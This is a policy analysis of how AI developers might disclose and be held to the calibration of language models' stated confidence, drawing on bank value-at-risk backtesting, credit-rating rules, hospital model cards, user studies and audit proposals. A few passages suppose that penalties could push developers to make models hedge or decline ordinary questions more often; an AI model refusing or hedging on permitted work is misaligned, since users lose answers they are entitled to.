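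Many investors also had little freedom to act on a rating agency's bad record. Regulations and investment mandates required them to hold securities with certain ratings, so a fund manager who distrusted an agency's AAA rating could still need it. A published calibration table would be similarly hard to act on if a law or a customer's contract required a particular model, whatever its results.

### VaR disclosures

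Jorion cites Basel Committee surveys in which the share of banks and securities firms publicly reporting value-at-risk (VaR) rose from 5% in 1993 to 98% in 2001. In the United States, a 1997 SEC rule required listed companies to publish figures on their market risk and allowed VaR as one of three formats.

In a 2002 study of eight large US banks, Jorion found that the value-at-risk (VaR) figure a bank published each quarter helped predict how much its trading income would vary in the next. *How Banks' Value-at-Risk Disclosures Predict their Total and Priced Risk* (Liu, Ryan and Tan, 2004) extended the test to 17 banks and found that the figures were more predictive at technically sophisticated banks and in later years. They also helped predict how much the banks' share returns would vary, even though VaR covered only the trading business.

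*The level and quality of Value-at-Risk disclosure by commercial banks* (Pérignon and Smith, 2010) was less encouraging. It found that banks published more about their VaR over time, but the quality of the figures did not improve. Historical simulation, the most popular method, estimates VaR from past market movements, and its results contained very little information about future volatility. The two studies used different banks, periods and tests, so they don't directly contradict each other, but more disclosure does not guarantee better forecasts.

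Hirtle found in *What Market Risk Capital Reporting Tells Us about Bank Risk* that when a bank's reported capital charge for market risk changed, the volatility of its trading revenue tended to change too. But differences between banks' charges added little information about their relative risk beyond the size of their trading accounts. If AI calibration figures behave similarly, they will help a customer compare a model with its predecessor more than with a competitor's model.

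Part of the problem was that the SEC let companies choose the format, the definition of loss, the period and the probability. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that technical choices alone could change a VaR figure by an order of magnitude. They also review a 2002 study in which banks' modelled figures for interest-rate risk did not predict later changes in income, but a cruder measure that banks reported to regulators did. This is an argument for AI developers to publish the number of right and wrong answers at each confidence level beside any summary score.

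A disclosed figure can predict risk even if no one uses it. In Liu and colleagues' review, the best evidence that investors do use such figures comes from companies outside finance. After these companies began publishing market-risk information, trading in their shares reacted less to changes in interest rates, exchange rates and energy prices. Investors apparently became less uncertain about how those changes would affect each company, or disagreed about it less.

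### Model cards in hospital software

In late 2023 the US health department finalised a rule, HTI-1, for electronic health record software certified by the federal government. It covers predictive tools that use AI to produce a score, recommendation or alert about a particular patient, such as a warning that the patient may develop sepsis. From the start of 2025, developers had to make 31 pieces of information available for each tool. According to *ONC HTI-1*, these include the sources and dates of the training data and the populations used to validate the model. Healthcare Dive reported that users should also be able to see known risks, inappropriate uses and how the developer maintains the tool. The rule includes quantitative measures of validity and fairness but does not require a calibration score.

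About a year after the requirement took effect, the department proposed to abolish it. ONC's official page on the proposed rule (HTI-5), *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, says the rule would "fully remove" these requirements, which the agency calls model cards. They would end the day a final rule takes effect. In August, The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal.

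According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the agency's reasons for the proposal included both a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In a letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels.

Model cards may lack demonstrated utility because they don't help, or because nobody has measured whether they do. There is little evidence either way. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites "model facts" labels as a way to help clinicians decide how far to trust a model, but the 2020 work behind that claim mainly proposed a design for the label. A doctor with a patient waiting is also unlikely to read a card with 31 entries. The hospital staff who choose the software have more time and a clearer use for it. A children's hospital, for example,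 could reject a tool that its developer had validated only on adults. A study that counted how often doctors opened the card would miss that benefit.

### How people respond to expressed uncertainty

Individual users are the best-studied readers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge.

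| What participants saw | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges raised users' accuracy by nine percentage points, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. But the researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped by making people more cautious about an AI that was wrong half the time. The same caution could lower accuracy with an AI that was right 95% of the time. People without the AI, nearly all of whom searched the web, did at least as well as any other group.

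The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with average ratings of willingness falling from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. A developer that makes its model express uncertainty more openly may therefore lose customers to a competitor whose model sounds more certain, unless customers can see which model is more reliable.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used many of the same measures with 192 people and found no gain in accuracy. Three groups saw uncertainty estimated from a real model, shown as a single figure for the answer, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on individual words. Participants who saw none of these got 65.7% of the questions right, and the three groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%, differences that chance could explain. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often. Figures for each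 reasoning step made people check less, opening the AI's links on about 32% of questions instead of 56%. They may have treated the detailed figures as a check in themselves, although models' uncertainty estimates are often overconfident.

Wording that better matches a model's confidence can improve people's judgement of the model without improving their decisions. Steyvers and colleagues had 301 participants estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right, and varied whether the model claimed to be sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The researchers then selected the cases in which this wording matched the model's token probabilities. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But on multiple-choice questions, where participants also had to give their own answer, their accuracy did not rise. When they departed from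 the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, so a warning is more useful to someone who can consult a reliable source.

Small differences in wording matter too. In the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time and "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time. The experiment was small, but a developer could not assume that readers would treat the two phrases the same way.

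Telling people a model's overall accuracy doesn't ensure that they use the model well either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% of the questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as on earlier ones, they would have done far better by accepting all its answers. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate.

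Other recent experiments found that an AI's expressed certainty affects how people feel more reliably than what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about a quarter of a point more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI expressed more certainty. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that highlighting uncertain words can reduce overreliance, but often takes extra time and does not reliably help people decide when to trust the model.

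### Businesses, insurers and regulators

A business that builds on a model can avoid much of this difficulty by setting a confidence threshold once and having its software apply it to every answer. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the companies that provide general-purpose models from those that deploy them, and notes that deployers are closer to the people affected. A published calibration table could help a deployer decide which models to try, but the deployer would still need to test them on its own work, as a bank must with a vendor's model.

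An insurer could use the same table to set a premium. Suppose a company lets a model settle 10,000 small claims a year at 90% stated confidence, and each mistake costs $500. The insurer should expect annual losses of $500,000 if the model is calibrated, but $1.1 million if only 78% of those decisions are right. Unlike a chatbot user, the insurer has a direct financial reason to study the figures, and it has enough cases for an average to be useful as long as the tested tasks resemble the insured ones.

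A disclosed record can matter even if few members of the public read it, because regulators can attach consequences to it. Bank supervisors have done this with credit ratings. A bank that uses the standardised approach can base the capital it holds for a loan on an agency's rating of the borrower. The Basel Committee's 2004 rules set a long-run benchmark of about 1% for the share of BBB-rated borrowers that default within three years. If an agency's three-year default rate for that grade exceeded 3% for two years in a row, supervisors would normally be expected to treat its BBB ratings as riskier, and banks relying on them would need more capital. The test requires a large sample and a stable meaning for each grade, which are harder to get for a language model that changes every few months.

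### A good average and a bad group

A favourable figure can do harm if readers apply it to cases it does not cover. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. These errors can cancel out in the overall figure when a test mixes easy and hard questions.

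| Questions | Answers | Stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 90% | 93% |
| Hard | 100 | 90% | 63% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

A hypothetical model has a calibration error of zero when the tester groups its answers only by confidence. A specialist clinic that sends it only hard questions will find it overconfident by 27 percentage points. If each mistake costs the clinic four times as much as a review, accepting 100 of these answers without review costs as much as 148 reviews, so checking all 100 would cost less. The clinic might have checked them if it had not seen the published calibration error of zero.

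Separate results for hard questions, individual languages or professional fields would expose this problem, but each extra group needs enough questions to produce a reliable figure. A developer could also choose groups that hide its model's weaknesses, unless a regulator set the groups, as is done for European banks' default tables.

### Developers who expect comparison

Disclosure can work even if customers ignore it, because developers read the results too. Raman and colleagues note that well-publicised audits have occasionally led companies to change their models, though transparency alone does not guarantee this. One of their examples is a 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini to an audit of commercial software that classified faces by gender. The original audit named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, and published their error rates by gender and skin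 tone. By the follow-up, their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for that group.

The comparison does not prove that publication caused the improvement, since the companies could have planned new versions anyway, and they knew which test the auditors had used. But the largest gains came in the group for which the audit had found the worst results, and an overall accuracy figure would have hidden those results.

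Pressure can also make forecasters too cautious. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 exposed credit rating agencies to more legal liability and regulatory scrutiny. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found that agencies then gave companies lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and that their downgrades became less informative. The study cannot isolate the effect of publishing performance figures, because the law also made many other changes. An AI developer under similar pressure could make its model hedge or decline to answer more often, which would reduce confident mistakes but give customers fewer useful answers.

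## Which financial duties carry over to general-purpose AI

Bank supervisors can hold a bank accountable for its forecasts because banking meets several practical conditions, none of which depends on money. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that model-risk management applies wherever an institution hands consequential decisions to a model and has to bear the model's errors: "Nothing in the discipline is intrinsically financial." But frontier developers often don't bear the errors. If a chatbot confidently gives a shopkeeper the wrong tax rule, the shopkeeper, not the developer, pays any penalty.

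The next table compares seven cases on five conditions that make a calibration duty workable.

| Case | Defined probability | Recorded outcomes | Known use | Independent checker with access | Consequence that matches the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's daily VaR | Yes | The next day | Yes | Supervisor | Mostly: capital rises with exceptions, up to a cap |
| A bank's loan PDs | Yes | After a year, and very few for safe borrowers | Yes | Supervisor | Partly: supervisors can demand corrections |
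| A bank's other models | Sometimes | Usually | Yes | The bank's own reviewers | Mostly left to the bank |
| Credit ratings | Rarely | Over several years | Partly | Regulator | Indirect |
| Language model on a test | If the prompt asks | At once | No | Anyone, for stated confidence | None |
| Language model in everyday use | Rarely | Seldom | No | None with regular access | Falls mainly on the user |
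| Language model doing one job for a company | If the company asks | Often | Yes | The company, from outside | Falls on the company or its customers |

A bank has to estimate its value-at-risk every day and a probability of default for every borrower, so supervisors have numbers to test. A language model's answer usually includes a probability only when the user requests one, and a different prompt can produce a different probability. A law would therefore have to specify how testers request probabilities before anyone could check them.

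Banks have few observations, but those they have come from their own business. An AI developer can collect millions of test answers and make chance errors as small as it likes, but more test answers don't make the test questions a random sample of what customers ask. Nor do they show whether the answers given to customers were right, which the developer seldom learns because few customers report mistakes.

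Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, good development of a bank model generally begins with a clear statement of purpose, and a bank that extends a model to a new use should consider further analysis. Even an accurate model can carry high risk if the bank misapplies it. The developer of a general-purpose model can't state a single purpose for it. Dixon warns that calibration results can mislead when people apply them to another population, model or way of presenting the question.

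Outsiders can check released language models more easily in some ways than banks' VaR models. They can't rerun a bank's VaR model, but anyone with an account can prompt a released language model for confidence estimates. Outsiders still can't see customers' conversations or unreleased versions, whereas supervisors can inspect the equivalent records at banks.

Penalties are the hardest part of the financial rules to copy. The Basel multiplier is meant to add back roughly the capital that a bank's faulty model left out of its requirement, so the penalty and the error are both measured in capital. An AI developer holds no regulatory capital against wrong answers, and the harm from a five-point calibration error depends on what the customer was using the model for.

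### A three-zone test for answers at 99% confidence

The VaR backtest is the easiest banking test to copy. A tester counts the wrong answers among those a model gives at 99% confidence. If the answers are independent, the calculation for 250 answers is the same as for 250 trading days. The test also has the same weakness, which is that a model that is right only 97% of the time will usually land in the amber zone, where the result is inconclusive.

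A tester can ask more questions, whereas a bank can't create extra trading days. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains how to set the zones for other sample sizes, using the same probabilities as for 250 days. With 600 answers, the amber zone starts at 10 errors and the red zone at 17.

| True accuracy | 250 answers: green (0–4 errors) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) | 600 answers: green (0–9 errors) | Amber (10–16) | Red (17 or more) |
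|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0.02% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% | 24.0% | 66.1% | 9.9% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% | 1.4% | 35.8% | 62.8% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% | Under 0.01% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

A regulator who wanted a single cut-off could reject any model with 11 or more errors in 600 answers. A model with 99% accuracy would then fail 4.2% of the time, and a model with 97% accuracy would pass 2.9% of the time. With 250 answers, no cut-off keeps both figures below 5%. Even with 600 answers, a model with 98% accuracy would pass about a third of the time. Separating 98% from 99% with both error rates below 5% would require about 1,700 answers.

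A tester needs about 2,000 questions to collect 600 answers at 99% confidence if the model states that confidence for three answers in ten. The official answers also have to be more reliable than the model. If 1% of them are wrong, a perfectly calibrated model will appear to get about 2% of the questions wrong, which gives it a 76% chance of leaving the green zone. Experts dispute far more than 1% of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam, so it couldn't be used for a test like this one.

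A green result describes the collection of questions from which the tester drew the sample. If the tester chose 600 answers at random from those a model gave at 99% confidence to a large set of pharmacy questions, the result extends to the rest of that group. It is no evidence about a customer's question on contract law. Suppose that 40% of the answers customers receive at 99% confidence resemble the tested ones and are right 99% of the time. The accuracy of the other 60% could in principle be anything, so overall accuracy lies between

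$$0.4 \times 0.99 + 0.6 \times 0 = 39.6\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4 \times 0.99 + 0.6 \times 1 = 99.6\%.$$

Asking more pharmacy questions can't rule out the lower figure, though nobody expects it. Grading a random sample of real conversations could narrow the range, but the developer would have to protect customers' privacy and pay experts to establish the right answers.

### Voluntary reporting norms

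Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose making it standard practice for researchers to report a calibration score with every benchmark result. Major leaderboards would add a column for the score, and reviewers of scientific papers would treat a missing score as a fault, much like leaving out basic training settings.

Where a benchmark already marks answers right or wrong, reporting calibration takes little extra work. Developers would benefit too, because they use models to grade other models and to write training data, and overconfidence can spoil both. Norms are easier to revise than laws, which is useful while researchers still disagree about how to score long answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would have developers start reporting on the simpler tasks now, while research on long answers continues.

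The obvious weakness is that a developer with bad results can keep quiet. OpenAI published calibration charts for GPT-4, but the practice did not last. Similarly, machine translation researchers have software that predicts a translation's quality without a reference version, but they rarely report its scores beside the usual ones, even though this would be easy.

Leaderboard operators can partly overcome this by testing released models themselves, but they can't test models before release or those that a company uses only internally. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers, but this would also depend on benchmark developers choosing to do so.

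### Mandatory disclosure by a fixed protocol

A law could instead require developers to run a standard test and publish the results, without setting a pass mark. The test would fix the questions, the prompt, the groups and the treatment of refusals. Developers would publish the number of right and wrong answers at each confidence level, much as banks publish predicted and actual defaults. A common test would make models easier to compare and stop developers from omitting embarrassing results.

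In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a standard format, modelled on banks' Pillar 3 disclosures, for reporting other AI risks. It would set what companies report but not how they manage risk internally. The plan would begin as a voluntary pilot and could later become law. It covers models that developers use internally, and the reports would go to a government clearing house.

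Texas has already imposed a narrow disclosure duty on one company. Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. A settlement with the state's attorney general requires the company to disclose what the metric means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor, according to Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. Pieces denied wrongdoing and agreed to comply for five years. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reported that at least four major Texas hospitals used the product.

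The method matters because such a low rate is very hard to establish. If the rate is per summary, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to show with 95% confidence that it is below one in 100,000. But the settlement concerns figures the company advertises, so a competitor could avoid the same trouble by advertising none. A general duty to publish such figures would remove that advantage.

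Disclosure laws can also fail through weak enforcement. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) criticises California's training-data law, AB 2013, on this ground and compares it to nutrition labelling, with "high aspirations coupled with low enforcement". State governments have little AI expertise, and enforcing disclosure can divert resources from policing more harmful practices. Disclosure can also expose developers to lawsuits, which discourages them from disclosing fully.

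A calibration table is easier to check than a summary of training data, because outsiders can ask the released model similar questions. That weakens the objection about expertise. Developers would still risk lawsuits, since a customer harmed by a confident mistake could cite the developer's own table in court.

#### Cost and timing

Writing the questions costs much more than running the test. Suppose each question costs $200 to write and check, and the protocol needs 2,000 questions in each of ten fields. The full set would cost $4 million, or $800,000 each if five developers shared it. California's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so a developer just above that threshold would spend about 0.16% of its revenue. Replacing leaked questions would add to the cost, and a small company could be unable to afford the same amount. Mehta would scale requirements to a developer's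 capabilities and reach, sparing small and open-source projects the heaviest compliance work.

Requiring a finished report before release could do more damage than the cost of the report, because everyone waiting for the release will press the testers to hurry. A rule tied to public release also misses models that a company uses only internally. Mehta points out that internal use often comes first and involves the most capable versions. Overconfidence in those models could affect the developer's own research or safety testing long before any customer sees it.

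Quarterly reports would give developers more time and could cover important internal models, but customers might use a new model for weeks before they saw its test results. A law could require a short test at release and the full table in the next quarterly report. If the short test found a serious problem, the developer would have to warn customers immediately.

### Disclosure validated by an outside body

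An outside body could keep the test questions, run them on the version of the model that customers use, and compare the results with the developer's report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publication alone can't establish well-founded trust in frontier AI companies, because many important details are confidential and take expertise to interpret, and outsiders have reason to doubt companies that check their own work. They recommend that auditors be able to set the metrics themselves. In support, they cite tests by British and US government institutes that found safety problems, which developers fixed before release.

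Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle for calibration than for most audits, because testers can check stated confidence with only the access a customer has. In Mehta's measure of safety testing, an hour with customer-level access counts for a fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model's internals. Those weights are placeholders, but the difference makes sense when testers are looking for hidden dangers, and matters less when they are checking a figure visible in the model's output.

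Validators who want to know why a model is overconfident may need training records or token probabilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators could receive the full report, and the public could receive a shorter version.

#### When the model changes every few months

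*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that bank validation implicitly assumes a model's outputs stay stable between reviews. But a language model may change several times before a slow audit ends. To address this, Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each audit finding, so that the finding lapses when they no longer hold. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated checks would run between reviews.

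Faster checks give weaker evidence. Suppose a validator checks only 150 answers that each new version gave with 99% confidence, and fails the version if four or more are wrong. This would fail a version that is right on 99% of such answers 6.5% of the time, and pass one that is right on only 97% of them 34% of the time. The check could show that a version needs the full test, but passing it wouldn't justify reusing the old version's results.

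#### Who pays the auditor

A more serious objection is that an auditor who depends on the developer for fees or access may be too lenient. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it still had to worry about losing access. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of US listed companies.

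These safeguards would take time to build, and there are still too few qualified auditors. A calibration test is a reasonable place to start because it needs less access than a full safety audit. If audits were voluntary, developers that submitted to them would bear costs their competitors avoided. Brundage and colleagues therefore stress wide participation, and a legal requirement like the one in Illinois would help secure it.

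### Thresholds with penalties

A regulator could also attach consequences to the three zones. A green result would require no action, and an amber one would require an explanation and a larger test. A red result would require the developer to correct the model's confidence, warn customers or restrict some uses, with fines if it did nothing.

Although its backtest had limited statistical power, the Basel Committee preferred a clear but imperfect framework to one that relied purely on judgement or had no incentives. The same argument applies to AI, because a developer can more easily ignore a bad figure in a published table than a rule that stops it from selling a product.

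Mehta proposes graded controls for frontier AI, based on a model's potential reach, how thoroughly experts have tested it and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. Worse scores would lead to more audits, tighter limits on the model's tools or slower deployment. The scores would cover periods of weeks to a few quarters, far shorter than banking cycles, and the controls could tighten immediately after a dangerous test result. A regulator could tie similar controls to calibration, which is not one of the three measures.

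China already has a pass mark for another property of AI output. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, requires at least 90% of the sampled content from a public generative AI service to be free of 31 listed risks, which include political content that the state prohibits. The standard took effect in November 2025, and its recommended test uses at least 2,000 questions, which the provider should update every month. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given fierce competition and the rapid turnover of models. The standard shows that a government can write such a threshold, but it is weak evidence that the threshold changes developers' behaviour.

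#### Penalties and excessive hedging

A penalty for overconfidence gives developers a reason to make their models hedge. The one-sided bank test has the same fault, but an AI test can avoid part of the problem by checking for underconfidence as well. If a model that is right 99% of the time starts stating 90% confidence, a tester should expect about 60 errors in 600 answers but will find about six, a difference far too large to be chance.

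A calibration rule should check refusals separately. The Chinese standard calls for at least 500 questions that a model should not refuse, and another set that it should. The rule could likewise require developers to test a model on ordinary questions that a useful model ought to answer, and to report how many it declined. It should also require them to report AUROC, to detect a model that states its average accuracy as its confidence every time.

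A single pass mark for every use is harder to defend, and a uniform fine would not match the harm in each case. A regulator could instead require a correction proportionate to the error, such as telling customers that answers labelled 99% confident have been right about 97% of the time. Stricter penalties fit better where the law covers a particular use, such as medical software, and the regulator knows how much harm a mistake can do.

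### Dividing the work between developers and deployers

If the right threshold depends on the use, the companies that deploy a model are the obvious ones to set it. They know the task, can often record the outcomes, and may have to pay for mistakes. US guidance already makes banks responsible for validating the models they buy. That guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must still face its risks. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in coverage.

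*Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) describes how a bank can validate a generative AI system. Validators examine the choice of model and any extra training, review the prompts, and analyse the results, including whether the system is robust. They also check how the bank has built the system into its software and plans to monitor its performance. Most of these checks concern the bank's own choices, which the model's developer may never see.

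But a deployer can't change the training reward that made the model overconfident, and many small businesses have nobody who could run a calibration test. Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer's improvements benefit many products at once, and that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model.

A split would give each side the work for which it has the information:

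| Task | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Runs the standard test across fields and languages | Tests a sample of its own cases |
| Information | Publishes the counts, the prompt, the version and known weak areas | Reports large gaps to the developer |
| Threshold | Explains what the stated confidence refers to | Sets the level for human review from its own costs |
| Changes | Gives notice of updates and repeats the test | Retests after an update or a new use |
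| Bad results | Corrects the model's confidence or warns customers | Adds reviews or stops the use |

Suppose an insurer lets a model settle small claims without review when it states 99% confidence. In the developer's test, the model got 594 of 600 answers right at that confidence level. The insurer checks 250 of its own claims and finds eight mistakes. A model with 99% accuracy would make eight or more only 0.4% of the time. The developer's figure can therefore be correct for its test but wrong for these claims, where the insurer's sample suggests accuracy of about 97%. If a mistake costs fifty times as much as a human review, skipping review saves money only when the model is right more than 98% of the time, so the insurer should send these claims to a person.

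A developer that runs its own public chatbot is also the deployer, so both columns apply to it. Most of its users have no validation staff, and only the developer could sample their conversations systematically.

Anyone can download and change an open-weight model. Brundage and colleagues limit their audit proposal to closed-weight models because open ones raise different problems of access and control. Open weights make some validation easier, since outsiders can read token probabilities and keep testing a fixed version without permission. The original developer could reasonably be responsible for the version it published. A company that retrains the model and sells the result would have to repeat the tests, because the old results may no longer apply. Disclosure rules are unlikely to reach people who modify the model privately.

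Deployers could also supply the evidence developers lack. If fifty companies each contributed 250 cases with known outcomes, the pool would hold 12,500 results from real work. Banks already pool their default records through Global Credit Data. The AI pool would still leave out users who never record outcomes, and companies might withhold their worst cases. A validator would have to sample cases directly from company records and report each kind of work separately.
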